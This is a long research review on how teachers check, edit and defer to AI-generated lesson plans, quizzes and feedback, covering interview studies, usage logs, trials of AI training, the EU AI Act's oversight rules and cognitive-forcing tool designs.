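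In the study's clearest case of checking, a computer science teacher used AI to generate a twelve-question exam paper and found that three or four of the questions matched the textbook. His students' exam would be based on that book, so the other eight or nine were unsuitable, though nothing suggests they were incorrect. At this rate, he would need to generate 36 to 48 questions to get twelve usable ones. He kept using AI for exam papers and checked each one against the textbook, which he thought turned AI from a risk into an asset. Giving the AI the relevant chapter first would probably have helped a great deal, and Farooq and colleagues recommend that tools prompt teachers for it.

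### What American teachers say they check

Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Relief or displacement?*, interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district in spring 2025. The district had encouraged teachers to try AI early on, and most of them used ChatGPT, MagicSchool AI (a platform for teachers) or both. Several thought it was unacceptable to use an AI-generated lesson plan or feedback without reviewing it. A social studies teacher had seen ChatGPT get dates wrong, and another teacher said she fact-checked almost everything before posting it. A teacher of pupils learning English reviewed AI's text so that it would still sound like her. One high-school teacher heavily rewrote test questions about graphs because the AI couldn't read the graphs, which current models mostly can.

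These checks require different knowledge. Most teachers can tell at a glance whether a letter to parents sounds like them, and they can look up a date, but they can't look up whether a quiz would expose what their class has misunderstood. A teacher could therefore truthfully say they had checked everything and still have missed the fractions problem.

Some teachers also give up on the AI instead of fixing its output. A teacher in her first or second year said she just moves on when a prompt doesn't work and she has to keep editing it. This takes less time than repairing the output, and pupils never see it.

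### Who has time to check

Conditions in Punjab varied a lot between schools. A mathematics teacher at a government school had classes of 50 to 70 and also had to work on polio campaigns, elections and exam supervision, which could take up a month of lessons. The teacher said of colleagues returning to that backlog of lessons, "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive." A private-school teacher with classes of 6 to 12 said work pressure wouldn't lower the standard for using AI's marking.

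According to the coding record, four of the five private-school teachers had strong support from their school for using AI, compared with none of the six government-school teachers. In the charity's school, a coordinator provided a second check on teachers' AI-assisted work. One college had banned teachers from using ChatGPT after an answer contradicted the textbook, but teachers kept using it informally, presumably without anyone else checking the results.

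The interviews don't establish that government-school teachers check less. The mathematics teacher with the huge classes was among the most restrictive in the sample, and the remark about not weighing the effects was about other people. Teachers without time to check may let more errors through, or they may use AI less, and interviews with 13 people can't show which is more common.

Both interview studies also depend on what teachers said, and few teachers will tell a researcher that they hand out worksheets without reading them. Farooq and colleagues didn't observe anyone's practice, and some answers were about what a teacher would do in an imagined situation.

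### What teachers change when nobody is interviewing them

Borchers and colleagues analysed logs from Tutoria, a platform for giving feedback on short written answers, used mostly by teachers in Brazil. The teacher reads a student's answer and tags it as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The AI then drafts feedback, which the teacher can send, edit or replace. Early versions used OpenAI's GPT-4 and later ones DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since surpassed both. The data cover 1,349 drafts and 117 teachers.

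Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts without changing a word. Fifty-seven teachers never edited anything, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds or more of their drafts. This looks very different from the interviews, in which nearly everyone describes reviewing and adapting.

However, leaving 78% of drafts unedited doesn't mean that teachers accepted them all blindly. They had judged each answer before the AI wrote anything, so they had already done much of the thinking. They may also have read a draft, found it fine and sent it. The figure for teachers who never edited is also less striking than it sounds. Teachers had 11.5 drafts each on average, but the numbers varied so widely that a few teachers must have had a large share and many only a handful. A teacher who edits at the average rate and sees three drafts has a 47% chance of editing none of them.

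Teachers' edits were mostly cuts. They shortened the drafts they edited from about 48 words to 41 on average, and usually kept the meaning close to the original. The share of these drafts that contained explanations or strategies, rather than only saying what was right or wrong, fell from 60% to 48%. A few edits changed more. One teacher replaced congratulations on a correct answer with a message calling the answer generic and incomplete, and another added a warning about plagiarism, which the AI couldn't easily have known about.

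It is unclear whether the shorter feedback was better. Students may be more likely to read it, and a long explanation can leave them little to work out themselves. But a student who doesn't understand the mistake may have needed the sentence the teacher deleted. No independent expert judged which drafts were flawed, so the logs can't show how often teachers relied on the AI too much or too little.

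Teachers also made only light edits in a pilot of an AI grading tool in Washington state. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, surveyed 13 of the 19 teachers who tried it. More than 60% could use the AI's marking schemes, most of them after minor changes, and nobody made major changes. The teachers were much more critical of the AI's scores. One had set an assessment out of 10 and found that the tool had marked some students out of 20. A mistake like that is easier to notice than a marking scheme that rewards the wrong things, which may partly explain why teachers distrusted the scores more.

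### What careful checking costs

In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked much more closely at how teachers improve AI output. Seven American mathematics teachers used GPT-4o to rewrite problems from their curriculum around the interests of their 12- and 13-year-old students. They wrote 143 problems using 558 prompts, an average of 3.9 per problem, whereas the teachers in the Turkish trial typically used two in a whole conversation.

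Teachers most often changed the popular-culture references, for example replacing one brand of crisps with another. They also made 92 requests about unrealistic numbers or quantities and 64 about unrealistic situations. One teacher told the AI that nobody can have half a coin. After the AI turned a problem about a plane into one about a car, another teacher wanted the driver to obey the speed limit. When a problem had students buying curtain rods, a teacher asked for something a 12-year-old would buy, and the AI changed the rods to posters. Teachers also caught a problem that tracked a person's weight, which could upset students of that age.

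In each of these cases, the teachers applied standards drawn from everyday life or from their knowledge of the age group. Because they were adapting published problems, the mathematics was mostly already in place, and only 16 requests concerned its difficulty or clarity.

This took about four minutes per problem, so one alternative version of a ten-problem assignment would take 40 minutes. The researchers had hoped for four versions of each problem, but they soon realised that spending 160 minutes per assignment was untenable. The students' ratings were also modest, averaging about 2.5 out of 5 for interest. Problems that took three to five prompts seemed to do slightly better than the rest, but teachers may simply have needed more prompts for awkward problems.

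These seven teachers probably checked more than most would. They had two hours of training that covered bias and readability, the researchers paid them, and two researchers watched and asked them to explain what they were doing. The study shows that teachers can notice a lot when they have time and someone asks them to explain their work, but it doesn't show how many faults they missed. The students did little to catch what the teachers missed. Of 446 student answers to a question about whether anything in a problem was inaccurate, 13 named something wrong with the situation and 5 named something wrong with the numbers.

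### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly, nearly all of them ChatGPT users, to describe tasks they had done with it. Participants gave 936 examples and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. One participant, a teacher, had AI make a picture for a presentation about hand washing, noticed that it contained no soap dispensers, and changed her prompt.

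People who trusted the AI more with a task were less likely to report critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting it (a coefficient of −0.69 in a logistic regression). The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in doing the task oneself, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's answer.

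If the same holds for teachers, those who know a subject least will check least, even though they most need to. That would fit the English trial, in which teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time. But people may well be confident in AI for a task because the task is easy and AI does it well, in which case checking less is sensible. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it measured the critical thinking people remembered doing, not whether they caught errors.

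Of the 319 people, 58 said they had difficulty checking AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know the field. Another 44 mentioned lack of time, including a sales representative who could lose his job if he missed his daily quota. Improving a poor answer was at least as common a problem as recognising one, with 72 people reporting trouble getting a better answer even when they saw that the first was poor.

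### The case for deferring to the AI

More checking is not always better for pupils, because a teacher's changes help only if they improve on the original. A biology teacher who has to cover physics and overrules a current model on a point of physics will probably be wrong more often than right. The same may be true of a tired specialist working late on a Sunday evening. If the AI's work is usually better than the teacher's own, a teacher who insists on rewriting it out of pride is likely to give pupils worse material.

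*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the main experiment on this in education. It asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Good praise is specific and credits effort over ability. After a short lesson on this, participants judged sets of 20 examples, some without help and some with a verdict from GPT-4, with or without an explanation. The researchers picked the examples so that GPT-4 was right on 16 of every 20. The table averages the four versions that included AI.

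| | Trained tutors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Correct with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 70% | 80% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 18% | 11% |

The AI alone was right 80% of the time, and both groups did worse than that when they worked with it. Out of 100 examples, the tutors avoided about 6 of the AI's 20 errors but rejected about 14 of its 80 correct verdicts, so they got about 8 more wrong than if they had accepted every verdict. In a later summary in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (2026), Chen calls this gap the "cost of human oversight" and describes a paradox in which expertise makes people work less well with AI.

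The evidence for the paradox is weak. AI help added about two percentage points for the tutors and four for the others, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.341). Without AI, the tutors, who averaged 22 years of age, did no better than the other participants, so it is odd to call them experts at this task. The experiment shows more clearly that the tutors rejected the AI's correct advice more often than the others did, even though their own judgement was no better.

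The examples the AI got wrong were hard for people too. Without AI, tutors misjudged 52% of them and the others 54%. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised these error rates by about 18 and 26 points, respectively. Explanations in words made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed.

### Why lesson preparation is different

In Chen's task, everything a person needed was on the screen. But a lesson plan has to suit a particular class, and even if the AI is good at fractions, its only information about that class is what the teacher has typed.

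Rejecting good advice also does less harm in lesson preparation. The tutors had to answer yes or no, so they gave a wrong answer whenever they rejected a correct verdict. A teacher who rejects a good quiz question can write another.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, checking as the Chen tutors did would be worthwhile if missing an error did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting something sound (14.5 needless rejections for every 6.1 errors caught). If the AI were right 95% of the time and the tutors checked in the same way, they would catch 1.5 errors in every 100 items and needlessly reject 17. Checking would then be worthwhile only if missing an error did more than 11 times as much harm. A wrong answer key might well be that much worse than a few wasted minutes, but a slightly dull activity wouldn't be.

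As AI improves, the case for deferring to it gets stronger for low-stakes material and for material where the AI knows everything the teacher does. The case remains weak where the right choice depends on the class. Students may also care whether the teacher has checked the AI's output. The one student Farooq and colleagues interviewed accepted AI's wording in feedback if it expressed the teacher's own reading of the work, but not if the teacher had pasted it in without reading it. Someone also has to answer for mistakes. Chen and colleagues ask who that would be if AI made the final decision, but don't answer the question.

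### Rare errors are harder to catch

The calculation assumed that people keep catching the same share of errors as errors become rarer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave good reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Engineers automate what they can and leave a person to watch for the cases that go wrong. But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. They also lose the skill they need to take over, because the machine does the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

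A teacher who finds 5 flaws in every 20 AI-generated quiz questions has a reason to keep checking. If the rate falls to 1 in 200, the teacher may find nothing wrong from September to Christmas and reasonably stop reading closely. The remaining flaws are also likely to be subtler, because better models make fewer obvious mistakes. Quizzes that are well written and mathematically correct but unsuitable for the class will probably persist longest.

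Teachers can read a worksheet whenever it suits them, unlike Bainbridge's operators, who watched a process in real time. They can also notice a problem later, when they teach the lesson and see the pupils' answers. But they wouldn't suspect a problem if pupils got full marks on the fractions quiz. None of these studies varied how often the AI was wrong, so it is still unknown how fast teachers' checking declines as the AI improves.

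If it does decline, telling teachers to check everything carefully won't achieve much. They would do better to concentrate on material where an error would do serious harm or where they have information the AI lacks. Software could help direct their attention. Borchers and colleagues trained models to predict from a draft's text whether a teacher would edit it. Given one draft that a teacher edited and one that was left unchanged, the best model picked the edited one about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. But a model trained on teachers' edits would tend to miss the faults that teachers miss, which are the ones they need help with. Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer.

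### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI in schools as "high-risk". Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias.

The Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers AI for:

- deciding admissions or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
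- assessing what level of education a person should receive
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

A system that marks pupils' quizzes would therefore normally count, but one that writes the quiz or plans the lesson would not. Systems that only do narrow or preparatory work and don't profile individuals are exempt, so it is less clear whether a tool that drafts marks for a teacher to confirm would count.

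These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Once the duties apply, schools that use a high-risk system will also have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't specify whether support includes time to check the system's output.

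## Whether writing prompts exercises a teacher's judgement

A teacher who wants more than a generic lesson from a chatbot has to tell it something about the class. Dourvas, Kokkonis and Kontogiannis (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Prompt Engineering as Reflective Professional Practice*, argue that this is valuable in itself, because writing a prompt makes teachers put into words what they normally know without saying. A teacher can leave gaps in an ordinary lesson plan and fill them during the lesson. But a chatbot has only what the teacher types in, so the teacher has to state the aim, what the pupils already know, and any limits.

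Dourvas and colleagues compare a full prompt to backward design, a planning method in which the teacher decides first what pupils should learn, then what would show they have learnt it, and finally what they will do in the lesson. They also apply Schön's idea of reflection to what happens after the AI's first reply. If the lesson isn't what the teacher wanted, the teacher has to work out what the prompt left unsaid, and so examines their own intentions to some extent with each revision.

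They present all this as theory for others to test. The experience of the American teachers who rewrote mathematics problems with GPT-4o gives it some support, since few teachers would think to rule out half a coin before seeing a problem that included one.

Prompting gives teachers an opportunity to spell out their reasoning but doesn't oblige them to. The weak step in the argument is the claim that teachers have to state everything because AI can't infer what they leave out. A chatbot will fill the gaps with guesses and return a complete lesson, whereas a substitute teacher given a one-line note would probably ask questions. The median conversation in the Turkish trial had two prompts, which suggests that many teachers don't take the opportunity.

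### Templates and the people who write them

Several frameworks tell teachers how to write better prompts, and Dourvas and colleagues describe two of the best known. CLEAR, by Lo, recommends that prompts be concise, logical, explicit, adaptive and reflective. IDEA, by Park and Choo, has teachers include essential parts, develop the prompt, evaluate and refine the result, and apply it with accountability. Dourvas and colleagues object that both mostly treat teachers as operators who need to get better output from a tool. The objection seems fair for advice about wording. Skill in wording prompts loses value as models get better at interpreting loosely worded requests, while a teacher's knowledge of what the class misunderstands remains valuable.

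Fill-in-the-blank templates raise a further problem, because the template's author has already decided what the teacher should consider. A teacher who reaches a blank marked "prior knowledge" has to think about prior knowledge, but doesn't have to realise that it matters. If there is no blank for likely mistakes, the teacher may not think about them at all. Dourvas and colleagues say they don't intend their seven proposed strategies as a checklist, but the strategies would raise the same problem if a school printed them as one.

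However, teachers filled in lesson-plan forms long before they used chatbots, and people still regard the teacher as the one who plans the lesson. A trainee may learn what to consider by filling in the same headings every week. A template could therefore work as a scaffold for trainees, provided that their tutors eventually take it away. It would probably help experienced teachers much less, because they already consider these things.

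### One lesson, three requests

The fractions lesson shows how much the form of the request matters. In the simplest request, "Write a one-hour lesson on comparing fractions for nine-year-olds", the teacher has chosen the topic, the length and the age group. Berry, in *A pair of ears in every lesson*, recalls that early requests like this, such as one for a Year 9 lesson on the periodic table, typically produced generic and often shallow lessons. Current models do better, but they still have no information about the class beyond the pupils' age.

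The teacher could instead fill in a template with blanks for the goal, the context and the constraints:

- **Goal:** Pupils can say which of two fractions is larger and explain why.
- **Context:** 28 nine-year-olds who can name fractions of a shape but have rarely compared them.
- **Constraints:** One hour, no common denominators, a five-question quiz at the end.

This takes a few minutes and some real decisions, and it gets rid of the unsuitable worksheet. But it doesn't fix the quiz, because five questions like comparing 3/8 with 5/8 would satisfy every line of the template. The ban on common denominators may even make such questions more likely, since they are the easiest to answer without converting either fraction.

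A third possibility is for the teacher to write the lesson before prompting the model. The teacher types in an outline that starts with paper strips, moves on to comparing fractions in pairs, and ends with five quiz questions, each of which happens to compare two fractions with the same denominator. The teacher then asks, "Don't rewrite this. How could a child get full marks without understanding it, and what else might go wrong?" A current model would probably flag that a child can answer every question by choosing the larger top number. It might also flag the absence of common denominators as a fault, and the teacher would have to know the school's curriculum to reject that criticism.

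| Decision | One-line request | Filled-in template | Own draft, then objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, age and length | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher |
| What is worth considering | AI | Template's author | Teacher, then AI adds to it |
| What pupils should be able to do | AI | Teacher | Teacher |
| What they already know | AI guesses | Teacher | Teacher |
| What to leave out | AI guesses | Teacher | Teacher |
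| How to explain it, and in what order | AI | AI | Teacher |
| Quiz questions | AI | AI | Teacher, after AI's objections |
| What to keep or change | Teacher | Teacher | Teacher |

The last row is the same for all three requests, so a teacher who sends a single line can still exercise a lot of judgement afterwards, though with less to compare the result with. A teacher who starts from a draft can accept every objection without thinking about it. A teacher needs knowledge of teaching to invent the question about getting full marks without understanding, but can copy it from a guide without that knowledge.

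A teacher who starts from their own draft has to plan the lesson before the AI does anything, so this approach will save little time and may take longer than planning without AI. Teachers who use AI because they are short of time are unlikely to work this way for most lessons.

### What a more specific prompt changed

Trust and Maloy also compared two prompts in their study of civics lesson plans, discussed earlier. According to *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans* (Klein, 2025), they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for a lesson on each of the 53 standards in the Massachusetts history and social science curriculum for 8th grade (ages 13 to 14). One prompt asked only for a lesson plan on the topic, for example the Articles of Confederation and Shays' Rebellion, and the other asked for a "highly interactive" one.

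The researchers analysed 310 plans containing 2,230 activities. Of these activities, 45% required students to remember information, 4% required analysis or creation, and 2% required evaluation. About a quarter of each chatbot's lessons included some multicultural content, mostly for standards that were already about diverse groups. Asking for a highly interactive lesson made little difference to quality.

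This is weak evidence about good prompts, because the more specific prompt added only two words and no information about the students, the aim or the limits. A game in which students race to recall dates is highly interactive, so the chatbots could have met the request without making anyone think harder. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might respond differently.

Trust and Maloy suggest more demanding requests, such as asking for activities at the highest levels of Bloom's taxonomy, the scale of thinking skills they used to judge the lessons, or for ten different ways to teach a topic. Maloy thinks teachers should form their own plans before turning to AI, and in one of the pair's example prompts, the teacher gives the chatbot a plan and asks for 15 ways to improve it. This resembles the request for objections in the fractions example. Trust and Maloy didn't compare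 this prompt with the others, and no teachers took part, so the study can't show how writing any of these prompts affects a teacher's judgement.

### Adding reflection to a template

*Scaffolding Generative AI as a Tutor* (2026) reports an experiment in Germany that tested whether templates help the people who fill them in, though the participants were students rather than teachers. In a single session of four teaching hours, 175 first-semester university students used AI to complete the same academic task. One group got a template for stating the goal, context and constraints. Another got the template and guidance on refining prompts, evaluating sources and reflecting on the work. The rest used AI without either.

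All three groups knew more at the end, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. Students who had guidance tended to gain more on questions that required analysis and evaluation, but that could be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more, so a modest benefit remains possible. Every group used AI, so the gains can't be credited to AI either.

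The knowledge scores came from a test, but the students rated their own critical thinking and reflective use of AI. Both ratings rose in every group. Critical thinking normally takes a long time to develop, so a rise within one session suggests that the questionnaire measured something else, perhaps the feeling of having worked hard. The researchers suggest that AI's structured replies may already guide students enough to limit what a template can add. That would also explain the result, but they did not test it directly.

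### Replacing the prompt with a concept map

If wording prompts is mostly a technical matter, software could handle it and leave the teaching decisions to the teacher. In *Concept Catalyst*, Mansi, Newton and colleagues (2026) designed such a tool for middle and high school engineering teachers. The tool produces questions to guide students' written work on a design challenge, such as building a bridge.

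The teacher starts with a paragraph about the challenge, highlights the important ideas in it, and arranges them in a concept map, a diagram of how ideas relate to each other. The teacher can also add ideas that aren't in the paragraph. Then the teacher selects some of the ideas, and the software inserts them into a ready-made prompt for ChatGPT. The teacher can edit, regenerate or delete the questions ChatGPT returns.

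The ready-made prompt that Mansi and colleagues wrote is also a template, but it mostly supplies wording that the teacher would otherwise have written. The teacher still decides what students should think about, a decision that a template with blanks for goal, context and constraints covers only loosely. The strength of the objection to a template therefore depends on which decisions its author has already made.

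Ten teachers tried the design in sessions of about 55 minutes, all working on the same bridge challenge. The software didn't exist yet, so a researcher simulated it by running ChatGPT out of sight. Five teachers kept revising their maps. One remembered that students have to choose how much glue and tape to use, and added construction cost under materials. Four said the AI's questions gave them ideas for new content, and some found the language too fancy or the questions too long.

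These are encouraging signs of reflection, but it is unclear what caused them. Drawing a concept map on paper or spending an hour explaining their teaching to an interested researcher might have worked as well. Seven of the ten teachers weren't sure what to put in the map until they read the sample paragraph. In the full design the AI can write that paragraph, so it could suggest the ideas that the teacher is supposed to supply. All ten also expected the tool to reduce their mental effort, one of them because AI would write the questions, although choosing the questions took the most thought in the fractions lesson.

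Mansi and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test whether the teachers planned better afterwards. Most of the evidence of reflection is what teachers said about the tool to its designers.

### A trial of training in Iran

The best evidence that training in AI use can improve teachers' own planning comes from Torki, Rahimi Esfahani and Kiyoumarsi (2025), in *AI-Assisted Lesson Planning and Teacher Development*. They randomly assigned 42 teachers of English at private language institutes in Shahrekord, Iran, to two equal groups. The teachers averaged seven years' experience. Every teacher wrote one lesson plan a week for four weeks. One group did so in two-hour sessions with ChatGPT (the paper doesn't name the version). A facilitator demonstrated ways of prompting, and the teachers used ChatGPT to generate, evaluate and revise parts of a lesson, then justified their decisions and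 assessed how reliable its suggestions were. The other group planned from textbooks, syllabuses and their own knowledge.

Everyone also wrote a plan without AI before the four weeks and another afterwards. This improves on the two trials of trainee chemistry teachers in China, which did not clearly measure what trainees could do alone. Scores for critical thinking and creativity run from 5 to 20.

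| Plans written without AI | ChatGPT group, before | ChatGPT group, after | Other group, before | Other group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | 12.4 | 15.8 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| Creativity | 12.9 | 16.1 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| Overall quality | 13.1 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

None of these scores is self-reported. The final gap in critical thinking is about 1.2 SD, which is very large for four weeks of training. If that figure is even roughly right, teachers can use ChatGPT during training and still improve their planning a lot.

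The trial can't show that writing prompts produced the improvement. The ChatGPT group also practised justifying its decisions every week, and the critical-thinking score includes marks for justifying decisions and considering alternatives. The other group practised planning but had no facilitator to teach them these skills. A third group that practised justifying its decisions without ChatGPT would have shown how much the AI and the prompting added.

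One teacher said that ChatGPT had asked why they had chosen an activity, and that "it made me stop and think". This suggests another explanation, because the teacher was answering a reflective question, not writing a prompt. Others in the ChatGPT group said they made the same kinds of comparisons in their heads when they planned without it in the final test. That fits the idea that they had learnt a habit of thinking, although the evidence here is only what they told an interviewer.

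Torki and colleagues don't mention blind marking in their account of the method, so the markers may have known which plans came from the ChatGPT group. Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. The paper reports that, averaged over both tests, the two groups didn't differ significantly in critical thinking (F = 1.02, where F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them), but its averages and standard deviations imply an F of at least 4.8. At least one of these figures must be wrong. The mistake may be harmless, but a trial with such a large effect needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

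### Trainees in Manchester

The University of Manchester has a larger project on the same subject, but its evidence is more modest. Staff found that trainee primary teachers were already using AI extensively, so they stopped debating whether to allow it and built it into the course. *Embracing Generative AI in Initial Teacher Education* (2026), which summarises the first year, reports that most trainees used AI for time-consuming jobs such as adapting tasks and writing model texts. Most also evaluated the output and adapted it to their pupils, the curriculum and the school. Staff had expected them to have AI produce ready-made lessons and to use these without scrutiny.

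These findings come from surveys, interviews and focus groups with trainees, tutors, mentors and school leaders. The project's leader had described it in *Flexible Learning Grant Proposal & Application* (Birchinall, 2025) as an exploratory study of these people's perceptions, experience and learning. The findings are good evidence that trainees can describe careful use of AI, and mentors' accounts supplement the trainees' own. But what people say about their checking may not match what they do, as the contrast between the interviews in Punjab and the logs from Brazil suggested. The school partners in Manchester also mentioned potential over-reliance as a risk.

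Teachmate's *Reimagining teacher training* (2025) makes stronger claims about the same first-year findings. Teachmate sells the AI planning tool that the trainees used and donated licences for the rest of the project. Its article says AI use appeared to improve trainees' professional judgement and that they quickly developed advanced prompting skills. Surveys and interviews without a comparison group can't establish that AI improved trainees' judgement, which should improve during a year of training anyway.

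According to the article, the university added sessions on AI literacy and prompt writing in response to early findings. Some of the careful use that the researchers heard about in the first year may therefore have come before the training. If so, it might have resulted from the rest of the course, or the trainees might already have been careful.

### What courses teach, and whether it works

Training in AI use varies from a page of sample prompts to a full university course. The guide in the English ChatGPT trial was near the simpler end. According to the project description for the trial by Roy and colleagues, the guide explained how to get started, included videos of teachers using ChatGPT, and gave example prompts for six uses. It was meant to help teachers find activity ideas, adapt materials and make practice questions. The trial didn't test whether the guide improved teachers' judgement.

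Universities that train teachers now aim to teach more than prompt writing. In its *AI Framework for Educator Preparation* (2026), AACTE, the association of American teacher-training colleges, says future teachers should evaluate AI tools critically, recognise their limits and biases, and decide when not to use them. At George Mason University in Virginia, trainees take a course on technology in primary and early-years classrooms that covers AI's benefits and drawbacks. *Why AI Won't Replace Teacher Judgment* (Klein, 2026) describes a session in which a student had an AI tool try to detect her emotions. In England, a lecturer at the University of Reading explains in *From nervous to knowledgeable* (Aspinox, 2026) that she uses the Department for Education's materials on AI in her work.

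Deciding when not to use AI is much closer to professional judgement than wording a prompt well, and it is also harder to test. A tutor can see whether a prompt includes the pupils' age, but would need to know a class well to say whether its teacher should have planned a particular lesson without AI.

There is very little good evidence on whether any of this training works. In its March 2026 review, Stanford SCALE found no high-quality causal research on developing AI literacy in students or teachers. Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review in November to include papers published by the end of June, which raised the number of strong causal studies from 20 to 52. Only 12 of these concern educators. The four new educator studies tested AI summaries of students' assignments, two tools that draft feedback for university teaching assistants, and the Turkish teaching assistant. None tested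 a course in AI literacy or prompt writing. The English and Turkish teachers received some training along with the tool, so neither trial can separate the effect of the training from that of the tool.

The November update doesn't list the Iranian trial, although the trial came out in the period the update covers. Walker and colleagues draw mainly on preprints (papers posted before journal review) and warn that they may miss journal articles, so the omission isn't necessarily a judgement on the trial's quality.

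Research on other uses of AI in professional learning has much the same gap. *Artificial intelligence enabled professional learning*, an evidence summary from England's National Institute of Teaching, notes that researchers typically measure improvements within the training itself, through self-reports or simulated classrooms. In some studies, teachers who helped design AI-generated lessons or tested them critically then planned more broadly, but there is little evidence that their teaching changed for long.

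The best reason to expect such training to help comes from an experiment with students. Walker and colleagues summarise the study, by Anand and Idan, in which 179 American undergraduates, mostly in engineering, spent three days studying how AI models work. Those with ChatGPT learnt more than those with other resources. Among the ChatGPT users, students who were better at prompting, filtering and verifying AI output gained the most, while grades and prior knowledge made no clear difference. These skills may therefore be distinct from general ability. But the students already had them, so the experiment doesn't show that a course could have taught them.

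## Tools that make users think before they accept an answer

A trial with doctors gives reason to doubt that telling people to be critical of AI output, and training them in how, is enough to prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, compared with one hour for the teachers in the Turkish trial. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar, 2025), the doctors' training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

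NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a study, run between June and August 2025, in which doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

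| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those.

Twenty hours of training didn't make these doctors safe from bad advice, but it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group, and bad advice might have hurt untrained doctors more. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the three extra correct answers given to the doctors with error-free advice, rather than from harm done by the errors.

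Another approach, long used in hospitals, is to interrupt doctors at the moment of decision, for instance with a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing and have tried to build them into AI tools.

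### Four designs

Suppose the teacher from the fractions example asks an AI planning tool for a five-question quiz and gets the one in which every question compares fractions with the same denominator. A designer could use at least four methods to make the teacher think about the quiz before accepting it.

The tool could hold back the quiz until the teacher has typed a question of their own. Writing one makes the teacher consider what the question should reveal and gives them something to compare the AI's questions with. A teacher who typed "Which is larger, 1/3 or 1/5?" would probably notice that nothing in the AI's quiz resembles it. But the teacher can get past this step by typing a single letter, or write a good question and forget it as soon as five neatly formatted ones appear.

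A delay is simpler. The tool shows a message for 30 seconds before it shows the quiz, which is meant to give the teacher time to form an idea of a good answer. The teacher can't skip the wait, but doesn't have to spend it thinking about the answer and can easily read email instead.

The third design puts an objection beside the quiz, such as "A child who compares only the top numbers would get full marks." The teacher has to decide whether the objection is right and whether it matters for this lesson. Judging an objection takes less knowledge than thinking of one, so the design is useful for novices. But they can ignore the objection or accept it as uncritically as they would have accepted the quiz.

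Finally, the tool could show the relevant standard next to the output, as Farooq and colleagues propose, so that the teacher can compare the two. If the standard is a page of the school's curriculum, the comparison would reveal that a worksheet needs common denominators. It would not reveal the weakness of the quiz, because few curriculum documents list the mistakes children make. A teacher in a hurry can also approve the output after only glancing at both.

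### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and correctly identified the ingredient to replace 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it suggested replacing a different ingredient.

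One version of the task had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing. In one, people decided first and could then revise their answer; in another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion; and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table combines versions of the same kind.

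| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. For the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

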